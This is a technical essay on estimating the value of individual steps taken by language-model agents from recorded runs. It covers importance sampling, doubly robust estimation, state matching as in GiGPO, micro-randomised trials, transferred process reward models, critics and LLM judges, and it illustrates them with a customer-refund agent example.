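After an early switch, at least 92% of the remaining recorded steps no longer matched the new branch. About three-quarters of these branches differed from the record at the first action. The controls also diverged from the record, especially with the 4B model, even though both models always selected the most likely token. That divergence is harmless for step values, but after a switch, the recorded ending comes from a different policy acting in different states.

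The paper also tested whether logs could be used to predict the outcome of a switch. Its stitching method looked up the new model's recorded run on the same task and assumed the switched run would end the same way. These predictions agreed with the real branches 97 to 100% of the time, but only because almost every run failed. In the five cases where either the prediction or the real branch was a success, the method was always wrong, missing three real successes and predicting two that did not happen. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of the five.

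Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate. The models were small and quantised (stored with reduced numerical precision), and the original runs solved only 0 to 3% of the tasks. The experiment also replaced the model for the rest of the run, whereas a step-value comparison changes one action and keeps the policy. Changing a single action might disturb the later steps less.

The same experiment suggests that recorded runs are better used to rebuild environments. Re-executing their commands rebuilt 707 of 708 environments with every exit code matching, so for self-contained tasks like these, a trainer can run fresh branches and doesn't need to reuse the endings of recorded runs.

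### Reweighting old runs

A second approach keeps each recorded run intact but counts it more or less heavily, depending on how likely the new policy would have been to produce it. For example, suppose that an older version of the refund agent wrote a clear email half the time and a clumsy one half the time. The current version writes a clear one 75% of the time. In 100 old cases, the results were:

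| Email | Old cases | Successes | Weight | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 50 | 45 | 0.75 / 0.50 = 1.5 | 67.5 |
| Clumsy | 50 | 35 | 0.25 / 0.50 = 0.5 | 17.5 |

The old agent succeeded 80% of the time. The weighted total is 85 out of 100, so the estimate for the current agent is 0.85, which matches the value before the email in the refund table.

When the policies differ at several steps, the weight of a run is the product of the ratios at each step. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, describe this standard method, called importance sampling. In the notation used here:

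$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)} \qquad\qquad \hat{V} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i R_i$$

The customer and the database respond to an action in the same way whichever policy chose it, so their probabilities cancel and the formula needs no model of them. The estimate is unbiased if nothing unrecorded influenced the agent's choices and the agent had a real chance of taking each action that the new policy might take. These two assumptions make logs sufficient for causal estimates.

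### How 10,000 runs become 67

Multiplying many ratios makes the weights very uneven, so a few runs can dominate the estimate. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), a paper on training language models with data from older policies, measures this with the effective sample size (ESS):

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The ESS equals the number of runs when all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 when one weight is much larger than the rest.

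To see how quickly it falls, suppose each step adds an independent, normally distributed amount with variance 0.1 to the logarithm of the weight. This is a modest difference between the policies, with a typical action becoming about 37% more or 27% less likely. If a step contains 200 tokens and their contributions are independent, a change of about 2% in each token's probability is enough to produce it.

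After $H$ steps, the log-weight has variance $v = 0.1H$, and the weight follows a lognormal distribution. Correct weights must average 1, which fixes the mean of the log-weight at $-v/2$. The average squared weight is then $e^{v}$, so for a large number of runs $n$:

$$\text{ESS} \approx n\,\frac{(\mathbb{E}[w])^2}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]} = n\,e^{-v}$$

With 50 steps, $v = 5$, and 10,000 runs are worth about $10{,}000 \times e^{-5} \approx 67$ runs from the new policy:

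| Steps | Variance of the log-weight | Effective sample size of 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3,679 |
| 20 | 2 | 1,353 |
| 50 | 5 | 67 |
| 100 | 10 | The formula gives less than 1, so a few runs dominate |

The exponential growth is not limited to this example. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) cites a proof that, under some additional assumptions, the variance must grow at least exponentially with the number of steps.

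The collapse can be severe in practice. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 500 intensive-care patients to evaluate policies that choose a treatment every four hours. Its main policy had an ESS of 1.9, even with the ratio at each step capped at 20. A separate policy trained only to imitate the clinicians had an ESS of only 2.46, because small differences at each step compounded over a patient's stay.

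Language-model agents have the same problem. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, tried to rank agents on four benchmarks using recorded runs of a different agent. The importance weights spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. Over six comparisons, the rank correlation between the importance-sampling estimates and the agents' real performance averaged −0.61, worse than the 0 expected from a random ordering.

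A common remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs. This keeps the estimate between 0 and 1, but if one run has nearly all the weight, the estimate is close to that run's reward. In the agent benchmarks, this version averaged a correlation of +0.48. Liu, Xiong and colleagues attribute some of its apparent successes to ties, which arose because some numbers were too small for the computer to represent. Their own method, a learned world model, averaged +0.82. But most of the comparisons involved only five agents, so the individual correlations are very uncertain.

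Another remedy weights each reward only by the ratios up to the step where it arrives. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that this does not always reduce the variance. If an agent's only reward comes at the end, the remedy changes nothing, because that reward is still multiplied by all the ratios.

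The old policy's probabilities may also be missing. Liu, Xiong and colleagues supplied these probabilities to the methods that needed them, but noted that such probabilities are often unavailable when a model runs behind a closed service or its developer has deleted it. A company that serves its own model can avoid this by logging the probabilities when the agent acts.

### Adding predicted values

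Doubly robust estimates combine the weights with predicted values, and use the recorded rewards to correct the predictions. For a single decision, the estimate from one run is:

$$\hat{V}_{\text{DR}} = \hat{V}(h) + w\left(R - \hat{Q}(h,a)\right)$$

Here $\hat{Q}$ is the predicted value of the recorded action, and $\hat{V}$ is the average prediction over the actions the new policy might take.

In the email example, suppose the predictor gives both emails a value of 0.80. The clear email succeeds 90% of the time, so its runs add an average correction of 1.5 × (0.90 − 0.80) = +0.15. The clumsy email's runs add 0.5 × (0.70 − 0.80) = −0.05. Each email accounts for half the runs, so the average correction is +0.05, and the estimate is 0.80 + 0.05 = 0.85. This is correct despite the wrong predictions because the weights were right. If the predictions had been right, the corrections would have averaged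 zero even with the wrong weights. The method is called doubly robust because the estimate is correct if either the weights or the predictions are right.

Jiang and Li extended the method to a series of decisions by applying the formula at each step. With a reward only at the end and no discount, it becomes:

$$\hat{V}^{\text{DR}}_t = \hat{V}(h_t) + \rho_t\left(\hat{V}^{\text{DR}}_{t+1} - \hat{Q}(h_t,a_t)\right)$$

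Here $\rho_t$ is the ratio at step $t$, and after the last step the final reward $R$ replaces $\hat{V}^{\text{DR}}_{t+1}$. Good predictions make the corrections smaller, so the estimate is usually less noisy than importance sampling alone. But Jiang and Li show that the variance can remain large even with perfect predictions if the environment is unpredictable.

For example, suppose the predictor correctly gives a case a 90% chance of success just before the end, and the case then fails. The error is −0.9, and if the run's weight is 50, the correction is −45. Averaging would eventually offset such a correction, but perhaps only over a very large number of runs. Jiang and Li also prove that the variance matches a theoretical lower limit in some settings, so no other unbiased method could have lower variance there.

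The sepsis study scored death as −1 and survival as +1. The doubly robust estimate for the policy that imitated clinicians was −0.48, with a 95% interval from −0.82 to +0.90. The estimate from the value predictions alone was +0.58. The effective sample of patients was too small to determine which estimate was closer to the truth.

Reweighting is more practical for one decision at a time. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) used a health coach's logs to evaluate its choices of tool and writing style. It treated each turn separately and capped the weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them. The paper does not claim that this gives an unbiased value for a whole conversation.

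A trainer doesn't need to reweight the later steps to estimate the value of an alternative action under the policy that produced the logs, because the runs that contain that action already follow that policy afterward. But those runs must also share the history before the action. If only one run does, the trainer has only one reward to estimate from, however it is weighted.

### Matching runs that pass through the same state

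If several recorded runs reach the same state and then take different actions, the trainer can compare their endings as if they were branches. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, use this idea in GiGPO, a training method that adds step-level credit to GRPO:

1. The agent attempts a task eight times from an identical starting state.
2. The trainer finds environment states that occur more than once, either in different runs or within a single run.
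3. For each visit to such a state, the trainer records the action taken and the final reward, discounted by the number of steps remaining.
4. The action's credit is its discounted reward minus the group's average, optionally divided by the standard deviation. The trainer adds this to the usual GRPO credit for the whole run.

Their illustration comes from WebShop. One run opens the wrong item, goes back to the search results, chooses the right item and succeeds. Another clicks on to the next page of results and fails. All three clicks started from the same search page. Suppose the discount is 0.9 per step, the wrong item came three steps before the end and the right one came one step before the end:

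| Action from the search page | Discounted reward | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Right item | $0.9^1 = 0.90$ | +0.36 |
| Wrong item | $0.9^3 = 0.73$ | +0.19 |
| Next page | 0 | −0.54 |

The order looks sensible, but the click on the wrong item gets positive credit because the agent later recovered. That click and the click on the right item belong to the same successful run, so their credit differs only because of the discount. The three results therefore do not come from three independent rollouts.

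GiGPO still trained better agents than GRPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model and no division by the standard deviation, it reached 90.2% on ALFWorld and 75.2% on WebShop, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% for GRPO. Finding the groups and computing the credit took about half a second of each roughly six-minute training iteration.

### Why real cases rarely match

GiGPO depends on repeated states, which are common in these benchmarks. In ALFWorld, fewer than 35% of the groups contained only one step. In the training runs of *PGPO* (2026), a related method, only 3.2% of ALFWorld actions had no match, and 81% were in groups of eight or more. An agent in a small text game has a limited number of places to go, an untrained agent often goes in circles, and all eight runs begin from the same state.

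Deployment offers one run per case, and the number of possible histories grows quickly with each step. If each step had only three possible outcomes, there would be 59,049 possible histories after ten steps and about 3.5 billion after twenty. Two million conversations, roughly a week's work for Intercom's Fin, would average 34 per history after ten steps but far less than one after twenty. Real messages can vary in many more than three ways. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that identical states may be hard to detect in complex environments. If no states match, the step credit is zero and GiGPO becomes GRPO.

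Even when two screens match exactly, the states may differ. For example, two refund cases can show the same order page although the agent has promised only one customer a refund by Friday. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that comparing steps with the same current state but different histories biased the advantages. Steps that matched in both current state and history were scarce, and their groups were small.

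In *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Fan and Liu (2026) tested a stricter matching rule that compared only steps with matching recent histories. Under this rule, 33.7% of WebShop steps and 44.5% of ALFWorld steps got no credit from the comparison, either because the step had no match or because all its matches ended with the same return.

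Runs whose entire logs match can still differ in ways nobody recorded, such as whether the customer has a dispute with the bank. If a colleague who knew about the difference influenced the action, the average over those runs is misleading, as with other estimates from logs.

A trainer can get more matches by accepting similar cases, but this introduces restoration error. Suppose the true value of a state is 0.85. Four exact matches would give an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 0.18. Two hundred similar cases with an average value of 0.75 would give a standard error of only 0.03, but the estimate would be centred 0.10 too low. Its typical total error would be about 0.10, so the similar cases would be better than the four exact matches. Forty exact matches would be better than either, with a standard error of 0.06.

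Newer methods combine both kinds of group. He, Feng and colleagues average the advantages from several groups and give more weight to those with longer shared histories. Fan and Liu keep strict matching for comparing actions but loosen it for estimating each state's value. For those estimates, they combine groups with different lengths of shared history, favouring large groups with consistent results, and add similar states when a group is small. A step's extra credit is the change in estimated value across it, as in VinePPO but without new rollouts. Their method had a success rate of 90.1% on ALFWorld, compared with 87.8% for the best comparable method, and 71.5% on WebShop, compared with 67.6%. Both studies used repeated attempts at the same simulated tasks, so they don't show how well similar deployment cases can replace each other.

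### Randomising one kind of step

A company can also collect better records by deliberately varying a step. Health researchers do this in micro-randomised trials, which assign each participant an action at random many times. *MCMTC*, a paper on choosing trial designs for digital health programmes, gives an example for people trying to stop smoking. Each time a person rates their urge to smoke, the app sends a supportive prompt with probability 0.5. The researchers then check whether the person smokes in the next three hours.

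One trial can test several choices at once. *Personalizing digital mental health* describes a 60-day study in which researchers randomly chose a message option and a time window each day. There were seven message options, including no message, and three time windows. Participants rated their mood three hours after the message. Because the researchers varied the type and the time independently, they could estimate the effect of each from the same data.

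For the refund agent, the company could identify cases where an email and a phone call are both acceptable and choose between them at random. The policy would handle the rest of the case as usual. The average effect of a call is then the difference in success rates:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \bar{R}_{\text{call}} - \bar{R}_{\text{email}}$$

Random assignment meets both assumptions for causal estimates at that step. Only one step differs from the normal policy, so the estimate doesn't need a long product of weights. With a success rate of about 80%, detecting a difference of three percentage points four times out of five would take roughly 2,800 cases for each option. A large support service could easily collect that many, but a small company may not be able to.

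The result is an average, however, not the value of one customer's state. *Designing m-Health interventions for precision mental health support* explains that the main analysis of a micro-randomised trial estimates the effect averaged over time, while secondary analyses explore when an option works better. Suppose a call raises the chance of success by 0.10 for 80% of customers and lowers it by 0.15 for the rest. The average effect is 0.08 − 0.03 = +0.05, and a trainer who used this figure for every call would reward the agent for calling customers it should have emailed. Splitting the results by a recorded feature, such as whether the customer has complained before, would help if the feature distinguishes the two groups.

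Micro-randomised trials usually measure an outcome soon after the action, which leaves little time for later events to add noise. For example, the trial planned in *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence* will measure whether a participant logs a meal within two hours of a reminder. In the refund case, the company would have to wait a week for the real reward and accept the extra noise. The meal-logging protocol also includes a check on whether reminders lose their effect with repetition, a risk for any agent that contacts the same person often.

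Live trials must randomise only among actions that would be acceptable for that person at that moment. In the smoking example, the app never sends a prompt while the person is driving. A company could vary the wording of an email among versions it has approved, but it should not send some customers a deliberately clumsy one or randomly refund accounts flagged for fraud. Live trials can therefore help an agent choose between reasonable actions, but the values of harmful actions have to be estimated elsewhere, such as in a test environment where mistakes have no lasting effect.

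## Can a scoring model trained elsewhere supply the values?

A process reward model requires branching only during training. Once it has learned to predict success rates from text, it can score the log of a case that nobody can restart. A company could therefore do all its branching in test environments and apply the trained model to real cases.

### Branching in one place and scoring in another

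1. The trainer collects runs in environments that allow exact resets, such as offline coding tasks or a copy of the order database with a simulated customer.
2. At many points in these runs, the trainer restores the state, runs several rollouts and records the success rate.
3. A language model with a numerical output learns to predict these rates from the recorded text $h_t$.
4. The company applies this scorer to its deployment logs. The change in score across a step, $\hat{V}(h_{t+1}) - \hat{V}(h_t)$, serves as the step's estimated advantage.

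Scoring is cheap, because the scorer only has to read the log.

The weak point is the move from one environment to the other. A scorer trained to minimise squared error learns the average result among training runs with the same text, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[R \mid h]$, but the company needs the average among its real cases, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{deploy}}[R \mid h]$. Suppose that 80% of the simulated customers are patient, compared with 40% of the real ones. With invented success rates, a perfect scorer would learn the third column below, while the fourth is correct:

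| | Patient customers | Impatient customers | Average in training | Average in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear email | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Clumsy email | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Difference | −0.05 | −0.35 | −0.11 | −0.23 |

The scorer would underestimate the clumsy email's harm by more than half, and adding more training branches would not correct this error. Real cases will also contain text unlike anything in training, and the scorer's predictions for that text may be wrong for other reasons.

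How much accuracy a scorer loses when moved to a new environment is largely unknown. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (Huo, Xing and colleagues, 2026) states that developers typically have to train critics and reward models from scratch for each environment, but it does not measure how those models perform when reused. A trainer could measure the loss by training a scorer in several resettable environments, applying it unchanged to another resettable environment, and comparing its values with real branches there, much like the calibration test for simulators.

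In deployment, the company can check the scores only against final outcomes. About 80% of the states scored 0.8 should lead to success. But a scorer, like PPO's value network, could pass this test by separating easy cases from hard ones, even if it misranks the steps within a case. A randomised trial of two approved emails, as for simulators, would be a stronger test.

Huo and colleagues score actions with fixed rules instead of a trained model. In ALFWorld, an action scores −1 if it gets a response such as "Nothing happens" and +1 if the response shows that the agent has opened or picked up something. Several responses in a row without progress add a further penalty. The method then multiplies each step's return by a weight based on these scores. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it reached 96.0% on ALFWorld and 78.9% on WebShop, compared with 95.3% and 80.3% for the best competing method.

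Such rules need no branches, but they detect only what the environment reports. A mail server, for example, confirms delivery whether an email is clear or clumsy. The rules also cannot separate good steps from bad ones in a failed run that earns no reward at any point, because multiplying a return of zero still gives zero.

### Labels from deleted steps

Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TrajEvolve*, train a scorer to predict whether a successful run would still have succeeded without a given step. They create the labels as follows:

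1. The trainer goes through a successful run in order and deletes one step, together with any later actions that become impossible without it. Steps already found redundant stay out as well.
2. The environment replays the remaining recorded actions from the beginning.
3. If the task still succeeds, the deleted steps are redundant. If it fails, the step under test is necessary.
4. A 1.5-billion-parameter model, the discriminator, learns to predict these labels from the run and the step.

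The replay needs no language model because the actions are already fixed. The first labels came from about 2,000 successful runs by a 14-billion-parameter model, and the discriminator then kept learning from the policy's new runs. Deletion can label only successful runs, so the discriminator is mainly used to find the first wrong step in failed ones.

| Discriminator accuracy | Successful runs | Failed runs | Overall |
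|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 95.1% | 85.0% | 90.9% |
| WebShop | 87.6% | 77.3% | 83.2% |

Accuracy was about ten points lower on failed runs than on successful ones, which supplied the training labels. This is a small example of the transfer problem. The comparison is imperfect because the reference labels for successful runs came from replay, while those for failed runs came from GPT-5.2 and may contain errors.

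A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the full method succeeded on 95.3% of ALFWorld tasks and 82.0% of WebShop tasks, compared with 88.3% and 68.8% for GiGPO. The discriminator explains only part of this gain, because on successful runs the method takes step credit directly from the replay labels. The method also trains the policy on edited runs, for example with redundant steps removed, and leaving out this editing hurt performance more than leaving out the step credit.

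Wen and colleagues also tested the method on ScienceWorld, which simulates science experiments. The method reached 89.1% on unseen variants of familiar tasks, compared with 87.5% for GiGPO. But they trained every method in ScienceWorld first, so the result does not show that a discriminator from one environment works in another. The method also needs deterministic replay to create its labels. If a trainer deleted the email from the refund case, the customer's recorded reply would answer a message they had never received.

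### A necessary step is not the same as a valuable one

Deletion keeps the later actions fixed, while a step value reflects how the policy would respond to the new situation, so the two measures can disagree. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, an agent has to put a clean knife on a side table. It searches two drawers without success, then finds the knife on a countertop. The table compares the two measures on some of these steps and on two from the refund case.

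| Step | Deletion label | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Searching a drawer that turns out to hold no knife | Redundant | Possibly positive, because the agent did not know where the knife was |
| Going to the countertop where the knife is | Necessary | Near zero if the policy would have gone there next anyway |
| Looking up a customer's order | Necessary by default | Depends on how much the information helps |
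| Sending a clumsy email in a case that would have ended well without it | Redundant | −0.15 |

The label for the order lookup is a default because deleting a step that only gathers information does not change what the recorded actions do. Deletion labels also have no negative value, so a harmful step in a successful run, such as the clumsy email, gets the same label as a harmless detour. These labels can help train an agent to work more efficiently, but a trainer should not read them as step values.

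### How a critic combines runs that each happened once

A company can avoid the change of environment by training a critic on its own deployment logs. The simplest training target for each state is the final reward of its run. The critic learns from many runs and can give similar predictions for similar histories.

Another option is bootstrapping, which uses the critic's prediction for the next state as the target for the current one:

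$$\hat{V}(h_t) \leftarrow \hat{V}(h_{t+1}), \quad \text{with } R \text{ as the target for the last state}$$

Suppose four customers received an unusual email, all four replied politely, and two of the cases succeeded. Another 1,000 cases reached a polite reply after other emails, and 80% of them succeeded. Averaging the four final rewards gives the unusual email a value of 0.50, with a standard error of 0.25. Bootstrapping instead uses the value of a polite reply that the critic learned from 1,000 cases, which gives an estimate of about 0.80, with a standard error of about 0.01.

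The bootstrapped estimate is better if a polite reply means the same thing after either kind of email. But if the unusual email annoyed customers and they were only being polite, the two failures were real evidence, and bootstrapping has discarded almost all of it. Matching similar cases by hand carries the same risk, but the critic does the matching internally, so the trainer cannot see which cases it treats as alike.

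Bootstrapping also passes errors backwards through a run. If each round of fitting adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$, a value $H$ steps before the end can be wrong by up to $H\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 20 steps, the error can reach 0.20, which is more than the effect of the clumsy email. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel, but those of a critic that consistently overrates polite customers would add up.

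PPO can also use next-state predictions when it computes advantages. *TPPO* sets out the usual formula, called generalised advantage estimation:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{\ell \geq 0} \lambda^{\ell}\,\delta_{t+\ell}, \qquad \delta_k = r_k + \hat{V}(h_{k+1}) - \hat{V}(h_k)$$

The value after the run ends is zero. The trainer chooses $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0$, the advantage is the change in value across the step, which is −0.15 for the email in the refund case. At $\lambda = 1$, it is the final reward minus the value before the step, which is +0.15. At $\lambda = 0.5$, it is −0.075.

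A low $\lambda$ keeps luck from later in the run out of a step's credit but relies more on the critic. If the critic overrates one state by $e$, the step that led there gains $(1-\lambda)e$ in credit and the next step loses $e$. Earlier steps also gain a little, unless $\lambda$ is 0 or 1. The trainer therefore needs a critic that accurately estimates changes in value between neighbouring states.

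### Critics often get the direction of a change wrong

*TPPO* measured these changes in maths solutions. At five training checkpoints, the researchers took 512 solutions and ran 128 continuations from each of nine positions in every solution. They then checked how often the critic's estimates matched the continuations on whether the value rose or fell between neighbouring positions. A standard PPO critic matched them 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last, no better than chance. In one solution, a false claim cut the measured chance of success by 0.99, while the critic predicted a rise of 0.04.

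Some of the disagreement comes from changes too small for even 128 continuations to measure reliably. But the result is consistent with VinePPO's finding that a value network could barely pick the best next step, and with the critic's rank correlation of only 0.29 in the C3 experiments.

*TPPO* changes how the critic represents values. When the reward is 1 or 0, Bayes' rule gives the effect of each new token on the odds of success:

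$$\log\frac{V(h_{t+1})}{1-V(h_{t+1})} = \log\frac{V(h_t)}{1-V(h_t)} + \log\frac{P(a_t \mid h_t, R=1)}{P(a_t \mid h_t, R=0)}$$

For example, a value of 0.75 means the odds of success are 3 to 1. If the next token is half as common in successful continuations as in failed ones, the odds fall to 1.5 to 1 and the value to 0.60. A standard critic predicts each value separately. The *TPPO* critic, which learns only from final outcomes, instead outputs an increment for each token, adds up the increments so far and converts the total into a probability.

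With the policy held fixed, the new critic predicted the direction of change correctly 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a standard critic trained with the same loss. For changes larger than their standard error, the figures were 53.9% and 51.1%. Even so, average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks was higher than with PPO. For a 4-billion-parameter model it rose from 34.6% to 41.6%, and for an 8-billion-parameter model from 37.5% to 45.9%. Small improvements in the critic may add up over many training steps, but a company still could not rely on its estimate for a single email.

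The paper also reports that the signs of the advantages agreed with the reference 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's did. This comparison used $\lambda = 1$, so the advantage was the final reward minus the predicted value. The new critic's values lie between 0 and 1, so the advantage is positive in every successful run and negative in every failed one. A standard critic can predict values outside that range, which can give the advantage the wrong sign. Much of the gain could therefore come from the limits on the output rather than from more accurate values for individual steps.

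*TPPO* trained its critics on fresh runs of the current policy. A company could train a critic the same way on old logs, since training requires only the text and a pass-or-fail outcome. But the logs would come from earlier versions of the agent, and *TPPO* did not test its critics on such data or on cases involving real customers.

### When outcome labels are enough

Learning from final outcomes need not take many more runs than learning from a reward at every step, according to a proof by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*. Their method fits a reward for each step so that the rewards in a run add up to its recorded total. A trainer can then use the fitted rewards to predict how well a new policy $\pi$ would do. With high probability, the error of this prediction is at most:

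$$\left|J_{\hat{r}}(\pi) - J(\pi)\right| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(M/\delta)}{n}}$$

$J(\pi)$ is the policy's true average reward and $J_{\hat{r}}(\pi)$ is its predicted average reward. $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ the number of recorded runs, $M$ the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ the allowed chance of failure. The symbol $\lesssim$ omits a constant. The proof assumes one of the candidates is correct.

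$C$ expresses the coverage condition as the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the new policy would produce a pair to how often the logged policy did. If the new policy takes an action that never appears in the logs, $C$ is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds.

Suppose a task has ten steps with two options each, the logged agent chose at random, and the new policy always picks the same option. The new policy's complete run is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as common as it was in the logs. But if the state is only the step number, each choice is just twice as common, so $C = 2$. The result is encouraging because the trainer does not need logs that cover every complete run.

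For a language model, however, the state is usually the whole text so far, so the last state contains all the earlier choices and $C$ is 1,024 again. Jia and colleagues note this when they apply their analysis to language models. The refund agent's logs have the same problem, unless the trainer can write a short summary of each history that keeps everything relevant to the outcome.

With the same $C$ and the same error, this bound also requires 1,000 times as many runs for a 100-step task as for a 10-step task. The guarantee covers a policy's average reward, not the values of individual steps. In the refund case, the only true reward comes at the end, so even a perfect fit would assign the email zero instead of its step value.

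Another of their results supports using scorers trained on a different agent. For any two policies $\pi$ and $\mu$ in the same environment:

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t A^{\mu}(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The policy that collects the most advantage, as measured for $\mu$, therefore also has the highest true reward. A company could train its scorer on an older agent's branches and still use it to improve a newer agent, if the scorer is accurate in the states the newer agent reaches. Jia and colleagues prove that using action values instead of advantages can fail. In a task without a fixed length, an agent rewarded with the action value at every step could collect more by staying in promising states than by finishing. But the result for advantages assumes that the environment stays the same, so it does not help with the move from simulated customers to real ones.

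### Asking a language model to grade the finished run

A company could skip the special training and have a general language model read each finished run and identify the mistakes. In the Qwen team's comparison, labels from a language-model judge were better than Monte Carlo labels at finding errors in maths. Agent runs are longer, and their mistakes may depend on web pages or files that the log only partly records.

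*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 annotated failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. A judge has to find the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This definition assumes the later actions would also be correct, so it does not measure how well the same agents would have done from that point.

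Three experts chose the reference answers by studying the logs, without running branches. They spent about 84 hours and were initially unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels. The results below show how often GPT-4o chose the same step as the experts. The short runs had at most ten steps and the long ones up to 130. In half of the tests, GPT-4o also received the correct answer to the question the agents were trying to solve.

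| How the judge read the log | Short runs, answer given | Short runs, no answer | Long runs, answer given | Long runs, no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 12.5% | 13.5% | 5.3% | 3.5% |
| One step at a time | 25.5% | 15.3% | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| Repeatedly choosing one half | 24.0% | 16.6% | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| Random guess | 19.1% | 19.1% | 4.2% | 4.2% |

The best method, which read one step at a time, averaged 14.2%, while random guessing would average 11.6%. On runs of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy fell to nearly zero with every method. The judge was better at less precise tasks. When it read the long logs all at once, 43.1% of its answers were within five steps of the reference, and across all runs it named the right agent 53.5% of the time.

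OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, reached 13.8% accuracy on the long runs. The results date from May 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so they don't show how accurate current judges are. Even a judge that always found the decisive error would show only where a run went wrong, not how much each step changed the chance of success.

### How knowing the outcome can bias the grade

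Giving the judge the correct answer raised accuracy in three of the six comparisons in the table, lowered it in two and made no difference in one, although Zhang and colleagues write that it helped in every case. Knowing the correct answer is also different from knowing how the run ended. Every run in Who&When failed, so the benchmark cannot show whether a judge would grade the same step differently after a success.

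A judge given the information that the customer reopened the case is likely to attribute this to the last email. But even if that email was the best choice available, with an 85% success rate, it would still fail 15% of the time, so the judge may describe bad luck as a mistake.

Grading only the failures makes this worse. Suppose an agent sends email A in 900 cases, 15% of which fail, and email B in 100 cases, 30% of which fail. If the judge blames the email for every failure, A receives 135 penalties and B receives 30. A trainer who added up the penalties would discourage A, even though it fails half as often. To avoid this, the trainer has to grade successful cases too and compare the results per use.

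A company could measure the bias by giving the judge the same log up to and including the email, with three different endings: a success, a failure and no ending. Any difference in the email's grade would then come from the ending.

Hiding the ending and all later steps removes this influence, but it also removes useful evidence, such as a reply showing that the customer misunderstood the email. The judge would then have to predict how the case will end, as a critic does. The company could check those predictions against the outcomes of many cases.
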